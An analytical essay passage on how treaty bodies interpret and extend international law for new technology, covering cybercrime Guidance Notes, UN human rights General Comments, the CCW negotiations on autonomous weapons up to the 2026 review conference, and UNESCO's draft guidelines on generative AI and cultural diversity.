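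The ransom demand itself is extortion, which the convention does not list as an offence. Police can still use the convention's powers to investigate it, because Article 14 extends those powers to collecting electronic evidence of any crime. They could order an internet provider to preserve its records, make a cryptocurrency exchange identify an account holder, and contact police abroad through a round-the-clock network.

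The note creates no new crime. Courts convict people under national law, so its main users are ministries checking their criminal codes for gaps and prosecutors deciding what to charge. It took less than seven months to write but came five years after WannaCry. The delay probably did little harm, since most of the acts the note covers were already crimes in countries that had implemented the convention.

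### Where interpretation ran out

Police often need evidence that a company stores in another country. In 2001 the convention's drafters could agree on only two situations in which police may obtain it without that country's permission: when the data is public, or when somebody with lawful authority to disclose it consents. Russia objected even to the consent rule, as a breach of sovereignty, and never joined the convention.

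A 2014 Guidance Note explains the rule through examples. In one, police arrest a suspected drug dealer whose mailbox is open on a tablet. They may read the messages if the suspect freely agrees and they are sure that the data is in another party's territory. For other situations, the committee could only repeat the drafters' statement that the convention neither authorises nor precludes them. The negotiators had deliberately left out a broader police power, so the committee could not have added one by interpreting the text.

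Governments therefore negotiated a protocol, which opened for signature in May 2022. It would let police ask a service provider in another country directly for a subscriber's identity. Fifty-two states had signed by the end of 2025. The protocol needs five ratifications to enter into force, and Costa Rica's was the fourth, according to a 2026 Council of Europe newsletter.

### AI-generated abuse images

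On 2 June 2026 the committee applied its method to AI, jointly with the body that supervises another Council of Europe treaty, on sexual abuse of children. In the Council of Europe's *Joint statement on AI-generated or altered child sexual exploitation or sexual abuse* (2026), the two bodies agreed that the existing offences are technology-neutral and cover such material however offenders make it, including altered pictures of a real child and images of a child who does not exist.

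However, both treaties allow a government to enter a reservation, a formal opt-out, for realistic images of non-existent children. Governments negotiated these opt-outs before anyone could generate such images cheaply and in bulk. The two committees could not cancel the reservations, so they encouraged governments to review whether the reservations were still appropriate. The treaties still do not require a country that keeps its reservation to ban fully synthetic images.

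The committees also advised that governments "may consider" holding service providers accountable when their tools generate such material "without right" and lack reasonable safeguards. This goes further than applying old offences to new images, because it concerns the design of the tool.

A wider study of AI and cybercrime has taken longer. A Council of Europe summary of a June 2025 conference concluded that the convention's offences and cooperation tools were "likely to be applicable" to many AI scenarios. The committee's working group was still collecting examples a year later. The Council of Europe's *Report on the 34th Plenary of the Cybercrime Convention Committee* (2026) records that the committee extended the group's mandate to the end of October 2026 and asked for the final study at its next plenary.

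### How the children's rights comment came about

The 1989 Convention on the Rights of the Child mentions the mass media but predates the public web. Its supervisory committee of 18 independent experts held a day of discussion on digital media in September 2014. Campaigners and academics then pressed for a General Comment, and a 2017 report for the Children's Commissioner for England made the case for one.

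In 2019 the committee published a short concept note outlining the questions it meant to cover and invited written submissions from the public. In August 2020 it published a full draft for comment. Governments, UN agencies, charities, academics and companies responded. The 5Rights Foundation, a British charity that campaigns for children's rights online, supported the work and helped to assemble the outside specialists.

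Researchers also ran workshops with 709 children in 28 countries, and the committee used the children's comments on privacy, safety and access. It adopted General Comment No. 25 in early 2021, more than six years after the day of discussion. Some passages apply existing rights online, such as the right to privacy. Others are much more specific than the treaty. For example, the committee wants governments to prohibit by law the profiling of children for commercial purposes, which no article of the 1989 convention mentions.

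### Who holds the pen

Other General Comments have come from much smaller groups. The 1966 Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights does not mention a right to water. In 2002 the committee that supervises it derived one from the rights to health and to an adequate standard of living. The head of an NGO had proposed the comment to a committee member he already knew, who became the rapporteur in charge of drafting it. The rapporteur and the NGO's legal officer wrote the drafts together, partly in the NGO's office. They brought in a World Health Organization official and a water specialist whom the legal officer had met at a conference. The work took about a year, and the committee did not publish the final draft in advance.

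This history and that of a 2007 comment on torture suggest three conditions under which outsiders help experts to develop the law:

- The committee faces a new problem or an unclear text and lacks the time or knowledge to deal with it alone. Members receive only a daily allowance for their weeks in Geneva and keep their ordinary jobs.
- People outside the committee have the specialised knowledge it needs. General enthusiasm for the cause is of little use to a drafter.
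- The two sides trust each other enough to write together, usually because they have worked together before.

The torture comment is the better test of whether personal trust matters. The Committee against Torture wanted to answer American and Israeli arguments that the fight against terrorism justified harsh interrogation, and it had many sympathetic experts to draw on. But its early attempts to work with them failed, and it finished the comment only after finding collaborators it could work with. Both comments were eventually completed, so they cannot show how often committees with the same advantages fail to produce one.

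The arrangement favours NGOs with an office in Geneva and personal ties to committee members. Outside drafters usually get no public credit, so a government reading the result cannot tell who wrote it. The children's rights committee dealt with much of this problem by publishing its draft, though this made the process longer. The Cybercrime Convention Committee gives outsiders less access. It held a session with civil society groups and companies the day before its June 2026 plenary, but only officials attend the plenary.

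### What governments object to

Many governments accept that experts may comment on a treaty but deny that they may add to it. They argue that states elected the experts to monitor compliance and never agreed to be bound by their views. After the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights issued its comment on the right to water, critics accused it of exceeding its mandate and endangering the credibility of the whole treaty body system. These critics included the United States, which has never ratified the covenant that the committee monitors.

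The dispute was sharper in 1994, when the Human Rights Committee, which supervises the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, claimed the power to decide whether a state's reservations were valid. It added that a state with an invalid reservation would normally be bound by the Covenant as if it had never made the reservation. Britain, France and the United States all objected. In the 2026 statement on AI images, by contrast, a committee of governments only asked its members to reconsider their opt-outs.

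In 2008 the same committee drafted a comment suggesting that its body of decisions, or states' acquiescence in those decisions, could count as subsequent practice under the law of treaties. Governments protested, and the committee dropped the passage but still described its decisions on complaints as "authoritative".

The committees reply that the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows for "general comments", and that they cannot review well over a hundred countries consistently without settling what the articles mean. They also invite governments to comment on drafts, and they sometimes limit what they claim. For example, the committee that wrote the comment on water left out a right to sanitation because members doubted that it had enough international support. In 2010 the UN General Assembly recognised rights to both water and sanitation, which suggests that the experts had reached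 the same view earlier than governments.

Digital technology makes the disagreement harder to settle. Shany (2023), in *Digital Rights and the Outer Limits of International Human Rights Law*, argues that some rights change so much when committees apply them online that only the name stays the same. Freedom of expression once mainly meant keeping governments from restricting scarce information, but international bodies now encourage platforms to moderate a harmful excess of it. Shany, a former member of the Human Rights Committee, also warns that some existing rights cannot be extended far enough. But admitting this before new rights exist would leave people online with no protection.

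He gives the example of the committee's 2018 comment on the right to life, which extends a state's duties to conduct that has a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on that right abroad. Under this test, a government that disabled a foreign hospital's computers could be violating the patients' rights. The European Court of Human Rights has refused to go that far, holding that a state's ability to interfere with a person's rights does not by itself bring that person under its jurisdiction. Shany thinks changes like the committee's may make human rights law less acceptable to governments.

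The objection seems weak when a committee says that an existing right applies to a new medium. It seems much stronger when the committee derives detailed duties, such as a ban on profiling children, because a government could reasonably protect children's privacy differently. The Guidance Notes avoid this problem because the parties interpret the treaty themselves, but for the same reason they rarely contain anything governments would find unwelcome.

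### What courts do with General Comments

The International Court of Justice gave "great weight" to the Human Rights Committee's interpretation of a treaty in 2010, but in 2021 it rejected another expert committee's interpretation. Qatar had sued the United Arab Emirates over measures against Qatari citizens, relying on a treaty that bans discrimination based on "national or ethnic origin". The treaty's expert committee had said that treating non-citizens differently could fall under the ban. The Court considered this view but held that the ordinary meaning of "national origin" did not include current nationality.

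National courts have also differed. In 2011 Botswana's Court of Appeal cited the water comment when it allowed a Bushman community in the Kalahari to use a borehole. In 2009 South Africa's Constitutional Court had declined to set a minimum daily amount of water, although the UN committee treats providing a minimum as a core duty.

### Reports, complaints and money

The human rights committees enforce their treaties mainly by reviewing reports. Each government reports every few years, NGOs send their own accounts, and the committee questions officials and publishes recommendations. There is growing evidence that this improves compliance. But many governments report late, and the committees could not keep up if they all reported on time.

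Individuals can also complain to a committee if their government has accepted the procedure. Eight Torres Strait Islanders complained in 2019 that Australia had failed to protect their islands from climate change. In 2022 the Human Rights Committee decided that Australia had violated their rights to family life and culture, and it repeatedly cited its 2018 general comment on the right to life. The three-year wait was not unusual, since the committees had a backlog of well over a thousand complaints by then. The committees' decisions are not formally binding, and a government that ignores one faces little more than criticism.

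The cybercrime committee relies on questionnaires. According to a Council of Europe workplan, it has completed three cycles of assessments, covering data preservation, legal assistance between states, and penalties. Governments must answer the questionnaires, but in June 2026 the committee was still asking for overdue replies on another subject.

The convention's better result is the spread of similar laws. *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*, published by CADE, a project that supports civil society groups in digital policy, reports that 134 states had offences largely in line with the convention by December 2025, up from 70 in 2013. Many of these states have not joined the convention, so it has served as a model as well as an obligation. The notes can't explain all of this spread, because the Council of Europe also runs a large programme that trains officials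 and helps them draft laws.

| Subject | First concern | First guidance | Binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | 2006 | 2012 | 2004, as the parties interpreted it |
| Ransomware | 2017 | 2022 | 2004, as the parties interpreted it |
| Police access to data abroad | 2001 | 2014 | 2004 for two situations; the wider protocol lacked ratifications in mid-2026 |
| Children's rights online | 2014 | 2021 | 1990, in general terms |
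| AI-generated abuse images | 2024 | 2026 | The existing offences, except where a state has opted out |

Interpreting a treaty costs little compared with negotiating one, but the meetings still need funding. The Council of Europe's ordinary budget does not cover the cybercrime committee's work, and the project that makes up the difference is funded only until January 2027.

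## 2013 to 2026: Talks on autonomous weapons

The cybercrime parties could agree that old offences covered ransomware, but a treaty body cannot use interpretation to ban something that no rule forbids. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980, allows its parties to add new rules. Its rules on weapons are in protocols attached to a short parent treaty, and the parties can add a protocol when a new weapon appears. Since 2013 they have been discussing whether to add one on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without an operator's intervention.

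### How the convention is meant to grow

A government that joins the CCW must accept at least two protocols and can choose which. The original three cover landmines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, and weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect. A new protocol enters into force six months after twenty states accept it. The convention has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel.

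The parties work by consensus, so a decision passes only if no state present objects. The convention does not use the word "consensus", but it requires the parties to adopt new protocols in the same way as the convention itself, which the 1980 conference adopted by consensus. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus has shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible".

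The procedure worked well for blinding lasers. Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) then held expert meetings on the injuries such weapons would cause. The US government opposed a ban until shortly before the 1995 review conference. In October 1995 the parties adopted a protocol that bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently. No army was then known to have used one in war. The protocol took effect in 1998. Armies gave up little under the ban, because they could keep the lasers they used for measuring distance and guiding bombs.

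### Leaving to ban landmines and cluster munitions

The same review conference could not agree to ban anti-personnel mines, and in May 1996 it only tightened the existing protocol. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a ban. They negotiated the text outside the CCW, under rules that allowed adoption by a two-thirds vote, and 122 states signed it.

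Cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, followed a similar course. When the 2006 review conference would not start negotiations on a ban, Norway invited willing states to Oslo, and they adopted a treaty in May 2008. The CCW parties went on discussing a weaker protocol, which the United States, Russia and China supported. The consensus rule had protected opponents of a ban, but in 2011 it also allowed about fifty states to block the protocol, which they thought would make cluster munitions respectable again.

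None of those three powers joined either treaty. Trade in anti-personnel mines still fell to very little, even among states outside the mine treaty. But the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved mines for it in 2024, and in 2025 five countries bordering Russia gave notice that they were leaving the mine treaty. The 1996 protocol continued to bind the United States, Russia, China and India. Leaving the forum gave willing states a stricter rule, while the weaker one still applied to the others.

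### From informal meetings to a draft text

Non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. That November the CCW parties agreed to hold informal meetings of experts, which took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The 2016 review conference replaced them with a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017. Despite its name, the group consists of government delegations and is open to every party.

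In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, their first agreed guidance on autonomous weapons. The principles state that international humanitarian law, which limits the harm armies may do in war, applies fully to these weapons. Humans remain responsible for using them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and governments must check that a new weapon would be legal before they adopt it. Other principles cover hacking, theft by terrorists and risk assessment. One warns against describing the technology as if it were human. Another calls the CCW an appropriate framework for the subject, which suited governments that did not want the talks to move elsewhere. Nearly all the principles restated existing law or good practice. They did not define an autonomous weapon or settle how much human control is enough.

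The 2021 review conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty. In 2023 fourteen delegations submitted a complete draft protocol, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. That November the parties instead asked the group for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The three-year mandate was the longest the group had received, and the parties asked the group to finish before the end of 2025 if possible (Netherlands and You, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*).

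The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, built up a "rolling text" that he revised as the talks went on. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), lists wording the group had provisionally agreed on, with the condition that nothing was final until everything was. The parties provided little formal oversight, and their whole annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

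The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026 (United Nations (2026)). The fullest account of the report is a Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention. A drone sent to patrol a valley for an hour and attack any tank it recognises would fit this description, but a missile that a gunner fires at one particular tank would not, because the gunner has chosen the target and when to attack it. The description does not specify a technology, so it would cover systems with or without machine learning.

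Under the report, governments should keep such weapons under responsible human command, limit their targets, duration and area of operation, and be able to switch them off where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too much.

The text had weakened during the last months of drafting. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that American and Russian negotiators got several safeguards removed, including provisions on ethics and oversight. The ICRC pointed out that the group had not agreed on any specific prohibition. A ban on autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects had wide support but was not in the final version.

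### How a dispute over observers blocked the review

The CCW holds a review conference every five years, as the biological weapons convention does. The seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and the Russian delegation blocked its agenda on the first day (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026).

The dispute was about observers, the organisations that may attend and speak but take no part in decisions. The European Union has been one since 1995, and in recent years it has used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war in Ukraine. Løvold reports that in the week before the conference, Russia's delegates set conditions for approving the agendas of two smaller CCW meetings. Observers would speak only in one slot at the end of the day, and only "in a non-politicised manner". If any state complained that an observer had broken this rule, the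 slot would end. Ireland's delegation called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say, and the United States objected too. Both meetings ended without adopting an agenda.

The consequences were larger at the review conference. Many international bodies can settle a procedural dispute by majority vote, but the CCW cannot. Delegates got round the veto by talking informally, with the EU and other observers shut out, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. The conference never adopted its agenda or rules of procedure, so it could not carry out its main purpose, a formal review of how the convention and its protocols were working, and it dropped the opening part of its final declaration. The review would also have covered landmines, incendiary weapons and unexploded munitions, which were unrelated to the EU's speeches or to autonomous weapons.

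### What governments wanted and what they got

| Proposal or decision | Text to produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Protocol | Draft to the 2027 meeting of the parties | 25 in 2027 |
| Compromise proposal | Protocol | Draft to the 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
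| Decision adopted | Instrument of undecided legal form | Report to the 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

American officials made the usual case for soft law, that governments can revise it easily and apply it without ratification. They added that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia's government also considered existing law sufficient.

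Other governments took positions in between. Two EU diplomats cited by Stanciuc listed the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Israel among those resisting binding rules. France wanted both binding and non-binding provisions, while Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. China and Iran were open to a new protocol, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). By midweek, campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one (Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

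*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the mandate lost its content in the last two days. On Friday afternoon the draft still called for negotiating a "framework protocol". Over the evening this became a protocol, then an instrument that was presumed to be a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the text called for states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russian delegates reportedly rejected both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone. A Brazilian diplomat said supporters of a treaty gave way because they feared leaving with nothing.

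The expert group therefore has two more years to draft an instrument by consensus. It will examine how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, which measures would help governments follow it, and whether the law needs developing. Its report, due in 2028, must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group meets from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and the parties meet from 10 to 12 November. The Swiss government, which chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", according to Jurist, a legal news site. That is partly true, because the previous mandate covered only elements of an instrument and the new one covers a whole text. But Russia and the United States can still block any recommendation in favour of a protocol.

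Three weeks earlier, governments had been much closer to agreement in New York, where decisions do not require consensus. On 29 October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The corresponding 2025 draft had asked the parties only to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

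### What the campaigners and the Red Cross achieved

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots got autonomous weapons onto the CCW's agenda within seven months, which is very fast for a disarmament issue. Its researchers then recorded each government's position, so that delegations could see how isolated the opponents were. Human Rights Watch, a founding member, counted 30 countries in favour of a ban in 2020. The 2026 figure of 98 covers a looser category, so the figures are not directly comparable, but support clearly grew. During one session in March 2026, the number of states willing to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text rose from over 40 to over 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. Drone warfare in Ukraine and Gaza probably persuaded some of these states without the campaign's help.

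The ICRC had more influence on the wording. In 2021 it recommended banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and limiting the targets, duration, area and scale of all others. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that in September 2025 delegations spent a day discussing language the ICRC had drafted on how these weapons work. The limits in the 2026 report closely resemble the ICRC's 2021 list, but the report presents them as advice on following existing law and includes neither ban. After the conference, the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

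Both organisations had hoped to repeat the laser ban by prohibiting autonomous weapons before armies depended on them, but it is probably too late for that. Brazil's delegate told the conference that such weapons "are already in use", and the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026.

### Is consensus worth its price?

Supporters of consensus argue that rules on autonomous weapons are of little use without the countries that build them. Japan's government made this case in 2024, when it called for effective rules involving all the states with advanced technology. A protocol that covered Japan but not China, Russia or North Korea would restrict Japan's forces but not its neighbours' weapons. Consensus also gives a text more authority with the states that accepted it. American and Russian officials cannot easily disown the September 2026 report, which their delegations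 approved.

That authority is limited because the report mostly restates humanitarian law from other treaties, chiefly the Geneva Conventions, which have 196 parties. The CCW's 128 parties cannot make a subsequent agreement on behalf of the rest, although a court might still treat the report as evidence of how governments understand the law.

The case for consensus is also weaker in the CCW than under shipping's tacit acceptance, because a protocol binds only the states that join it. Russia would have had no new obligations under a protocol negotiated by the others, so its veto mainly stopped other states from making rules for themselves under the convention. Governments still have reasons to veto a protocol they would not join, because a widely supported ban damages the reputation of states outside it and can make joint operations with allies harder. If a majority could overrule the major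 powers, some might leave, and the CCW would lose its one advantage over a separate treaty, which is the major powers' participation.

Consensus has kept those powers in the talks but produced few new commitments from them. The convention's most recent protocol, from 2003, concerns clearing up unexploded munitions, and the parties have not restricted another kind of weapon since 1996. Allowing votes on procedural matters only would have saved the 2026 review without forcing a weapons rule on anyone, but that change would also require consensus.

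### Leaving again

Governments that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the current talks, as they did for landmines. The head of the Norwegian Red Cross, Grete Herlofson, has urged Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process", and Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, says that treaties can take as little as 15 months to negotiate. The General Assembly is another possible forum. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, its supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3.

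Landmines were easier to ban, though, because armies could do without them and anyone could recognise one. An autonomous weapon may differ from a remotely controlled drone only in its software, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether a government was complying. Many of the countries investing most heavily in these weapons would probably stay out of a separate treaty. Such a treaty could still influence what its members buy and what they allow allies to do from their territory. It would not prevent the CCW from finishing its own text, just as the mine ban left the 1996 protocol in place.

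The 163 votes in October were for negotiating within the CCW, so they do not show that enough governments would take this route. Several of the 163 states, including some NATO members, prefer to stay in a forum with the United States. The new mandate also gives hesitant governments a reason to wait until 2028.

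## 2015 to 2026: Cultural diversity guidelines, digital platforms and generative AI

Unlike the experts on autonomous weapons, who have until 2028 to draft their first instrument, the parties to UNESCO's 2005 Convention on the Protection and Promotion of the Diversity of Cultural Expressions already had guidelines on digital technology before the arrival of generative AI (systems that produce text, images, music or video on request). They are now rewriting those guidelines, and creators' organisations have published clause-by-clause objections.

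### A convention written for any technology

UNESCO's member states adopted the convention on cultural diversity in October 2005 by 148 votes to 2, with the United States and Israel against, and it took effect in 2007. The World Heritage Convention protects places, while this one concerns films, books, songs and plays, and the industries that produce them. It mainly gives governments the right to support local culture, for example by subsidising film-makers or reserving airtime for local music, because such works have cultural as well as economic value. By February 2026 the convention had 160 states as parties, plus the European Union, according to the International Federation of Coalitions for Cultural Diversity (IFCCD), which brings together some thirty organisations of creators, producers and publishers. The United States has not joined.

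Article 4 of the convention covers creation, distribution and enjoyment "whatever the means and technologies used". This wording probably owed much to trade disputes. In the 1990s France, Canada and others had fought to keep film and television out of free trade commitments, and American negotiators were pressing for open markets in newer digital services. If the convention had covered only cinemas and broadcasters, the right to support local culture would have shrunk as audiences moved online. The parties later called "technological neutrality" a principle of the treaty in UNESCO's *Operational Guidelines on the Implementation of the Convention in the Digital Environment* (2017), although the term does not appear in the convention.

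### How the 2017 guidelines came about

Vlassis (2017), in *Building a digital agenda for the diversity of cultural expressions*, traces the guidelines to December 2012, when Canada's delegation raised digital technology at the committee of parties that prepares the conference's decisions. According to UNESCO, 35 parties and nine civil society organisations answered a questionnaire the next year. In 2014 France and Canada pressed for something more formal than discussion. Canada's delegates argued that because the convention was technologically neutral, guidelines would be enough and the parties did not need to reopen it or negotiate a new binding text.

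A small group did most of the work. An international network of lawyers, founded by two professors at Laval University in Quebec, wrote three reports on the convention and digital technology. One of the founders, Véronique Guèvremont, and an Argentine expert, Octavio Kulesz, then helped UNESCO's secretariat write the first draft of the guidelines. Vlassis found that proposals from Canada, France and Belgium strongly influenced the final text. The conference of the parties approved it in June 2017, four and a half years after Canada first raised the subject.

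Unlike the World Heritage guidelines, which a committee of 21 governments revises, the cultural diversity guidelines need the approval of the whole conference. When they have broad support, they therefore have a better claim to count as a subsequent agreement. Most of them are too loose to qualify because they offer governments options. The most likely exception is the paragraph stating that works "produced with digital tools" also have cultural and economic value.

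### Soft verbs and a firm duty to report

How much the guidelines expect of a government depends on the verb.

| Verb | Example |
|---|---|
| "shall" | Report to UNESCO every four years on digital policies for culture |
| "shall aim to" | Adopt or update policies to protect diverse cultural expressions online |
| "are encouraged to" | Set up groups of ministries on digital issues, with civil society members |
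| "are invited to" | Update media law |
| "may" | Improve the distribution of works from developing countries through co-production agreements |

The guidelines use their firmest verb mostly for reporting and planning, and the convention already requires the reporting. Online platforms and internet providers are only "encouraged" to follow the guidelines.

Two provisions cover recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which songs or films a user sees first. Governments should promote dialogue with companies to encourage transparency about the data behind algorithms, and aim to make recommendations include "a wide range of diverse cultural expressions". Argentina's delegation had wanted access to the companies' algorithms. A government can plausibly claim to have followed the guidelines by meeting with a streaming service once a year.

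Civil society is much more welcome here than in the weapons talks. The guidelines call partnership with it "essential" and describe how organisations can take part by consulting artists, submitting documents, speaking at meetings and contributing to the report their government produces every four years.

The provisions for governments do not mention artificial intelligence, but their neutral wording covers some uses of it. A chatbot that suggests films is a digital mechanism that determines what users see, and a song that a composer writes with AI software is a work made with digital tools. The guidelines also have gaps, which are a case of drift by inaction. They offer little beyond general support for copyright and fair pay to a musician whose recordings a company has used to train a song generator, and they have no rule for music without a human composer.

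### The decision to rewrite

Kulesz wrote a paper on AI and cultural diversity for the committee in 2018, but the parties did not decide to revise the guidelines to deal with generative AI until June 2025. A reflection group had reported on the digital environment in December 2024, according to IFCCD's *The Culture-Digital Interface in Recent International Normative Instruments*. The June 2025 conference also decided to keep studying a binding protocol, which IFCCD described as a commitment to work towards one. CDCE, its Canadian member, gave the decision's narrower terms, which were to analyse whether a protocol was desirable and feasible, along with other legal options.

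The draft guidelines went to the committee in Paris in February 2026. They have six priority areas: human creativity, inclusion, transparency, training, jobs and international cooperation. IFCCD's president, Guillaume Prieur, told the meeting that the draft needed "significant revision" (IFCCD, *Proposition de révision des Directives opérationnelles*, 2026). The committee allowed more time, and UNESCO ran a public consultation in the spring.

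The committee also recommended that the conference adopt a protocol. CDCE (2026) reported near-unanimous support for the idea, including from Canada, whose delegates had argued in 2014 that no new binding text was necessary. The parties still have to agree on the protocol's contents. The next conference is in 2027, and IFCCD estimated in 2025 that the parties could adopt a protocol in 2029 and would then need a ratification campaign.

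IFCCD expected work on the guidelines to resume in the autumn of 2026. *Ai sở hữu giá trị của sáng tạo trong kỷ nguyên AI?* (2026), in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Văn Hóa, reports that UNESCO held a conference in Paris on 27 October on promoting human creativity in the digital environment. As of December 2026, the 2017 guidelines still apply, and the parties cannot replace them before the 2027 conference.

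| Subject | First concern | First guidance | Binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital distribution of culture | 2012 | 2017 | 2007, in general terms |
| Recommendation algorithms | 2015 | 2017 | None |
| AI in creative work | 2018 | Draft in 2026, approval in 2027 at the earliest | None; a protocol is possible from 2029 |

### A creator's right to use AI

Creators' organisations supported parts of the draft. IFCCD's clause-by-clause reply, *Proposed Revision of the Operational Guidelines*, welcomed the principle on creators' moral and material interests. Under this principle, governments would confirm that an AI system's use of a cultural expression is exploitation that the creator should authorise. This would go further than some parties' own laws. The EU's 2019 copyright directive, for example, lets companies mine text and data they can lawfully access unless the rights holder opts out.

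Principle 1.2 drew the strongest objections. Under it, governments would recognise, on grounds of artistic freedom, creators' right to make their work with AI. Governments would also preserve the status of artists who use AI, confirm that a work made with the help of an AI tool is still a cultural expression, and make AI tools easier for creators to obtain. In some countries, artist status determines who gets social insurance or tax relief as an artist.

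IFCCD wants the whole principle deleted. It argues that international law contains no such right, that guidelines are the wrong place to create one, and that companies could pass off generated material as works of art. Seven international bodies, including songwriters' societies, musicians' unions and screenwriters' guilds, add in IFCCD's *Joint Advocacy for Operational Guidelines under the 2005 Convention* that a right to use AI could weaken the freedom not to use it, because employers may impose AI to save money. The International Authors Forum's *UNESCO Submission on the Proposed Amendments to the Operational Guidelines* also asks for the principle to be deleted, although it accepts AI as a useful tool and welcomes the draft overall.

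There is a reasonable legal case for a right to use AI tools, though. The 2017 guidelines already affirm freedom of expression "through any media of one's choice", wording close to that of the UN Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. They also call for direct support to artists who work with digital tools. If a ministry struck a composer off its register of artists because she had used AI to orchestrate a piano piece, that would raise a question of artistic freedom even without a clause about AI. Much of principle 1.2 spells out this freedom, so the claim that no such right exists is too quick. But a freedom to use a tool does not oblige governments to help people get it, so the part about access needs a separate justification.

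The worry that creators will be pressured to use AI is also sound. A right to use AI does not help an illustrator whose publisher insists on it. The parties could protect creators' choice of tools, including the choice to refuse one. That wording would address each side's main concern without naming a technology.

### Public money for human work

The draft would have governments promote human cultural expressions over synthetic (AI-generated) content. IFCCD proposed to add "reserving public support for works resulting from a human creative process" and argues that the draft largely neglects the threat to creative jobs. UN News' *Artists face steep income decline due to AI, UNESCO finds* (2026) reports similar fears from UNESCO's own monitoring of more than 120 countries, and IFCCD cites that monitoring report's finding that 79% of creators see AI as a threat to their livelihood. Reserving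 support could also protect grant budgets, because generated songs cost almost nothing to make and could use up a scheme's money before any musician is paid.

Another clause, by contrast, would have the convention's fund for developing countries support projects that "integrate AI in an ethical and responsible manner". IFCCD opposes this because the fund has little money and, in its view, UNESCO should not speed up the adoption of AI. It would accept a condition that any AI in a funded project be used ethically, but considers the word "ethical" too vague, even with UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics as a reference.

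The federation's position is hard to apply. IFCCD (2026) told the committee that a project's eligibility for the fund should not depend on the tools its creators use. But if public support goes only to works from a human creative process, a funding panel has to decide how much AI is too much. IFCCD accepts that many works are now "hybrid", but it doesn't want UNESCO to define terms such as "substantial human involvement". Each ministry would then set its own limit, and a film whose director wrote the script but generated the backgrounds might qualify in one country but not in another. Some national variation is harmless, since the convention exists to protect national cultural policy. But IFCCD most wants to delete the clause on AI-assisted works, which would have made clear to panels that using a tool does not disqualify an artist.

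### AI dubbing and translation

Clause 2.2.3 would have governments "promote an ethical and responsible use of AI for translating, dubbing or subtitling". IFCCD asked how replacing creative professions could be ethical. The joint statement added that human translators and adapters protect the integrity of languages and that the clause takes too little account of their copyright.

The argument for the clause starts with works that are never translated. Most films in smaller languages never get subtitles abroad because sales would not cover the cost, so cheap subtitles could help a director in Niger more than any quota. Most foreign books are also never translated into those languages. The convention aims to widen exchanges between cultures, and the 2017 guidelines already support "translation interfaces".

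Both arguments are good, but they apply to different works. AI subtitles for a film that would otherwise have none do not take work from anyone. The same software lets a studio dismiss the actors who would have dubbed its next series. The draft does not distinguish between these cases. A narrower clause could limit support to works with no commercial prospect of translation, although distributors would have an incentive to claim that their titles qualified.

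### Will "large language models" date the text?

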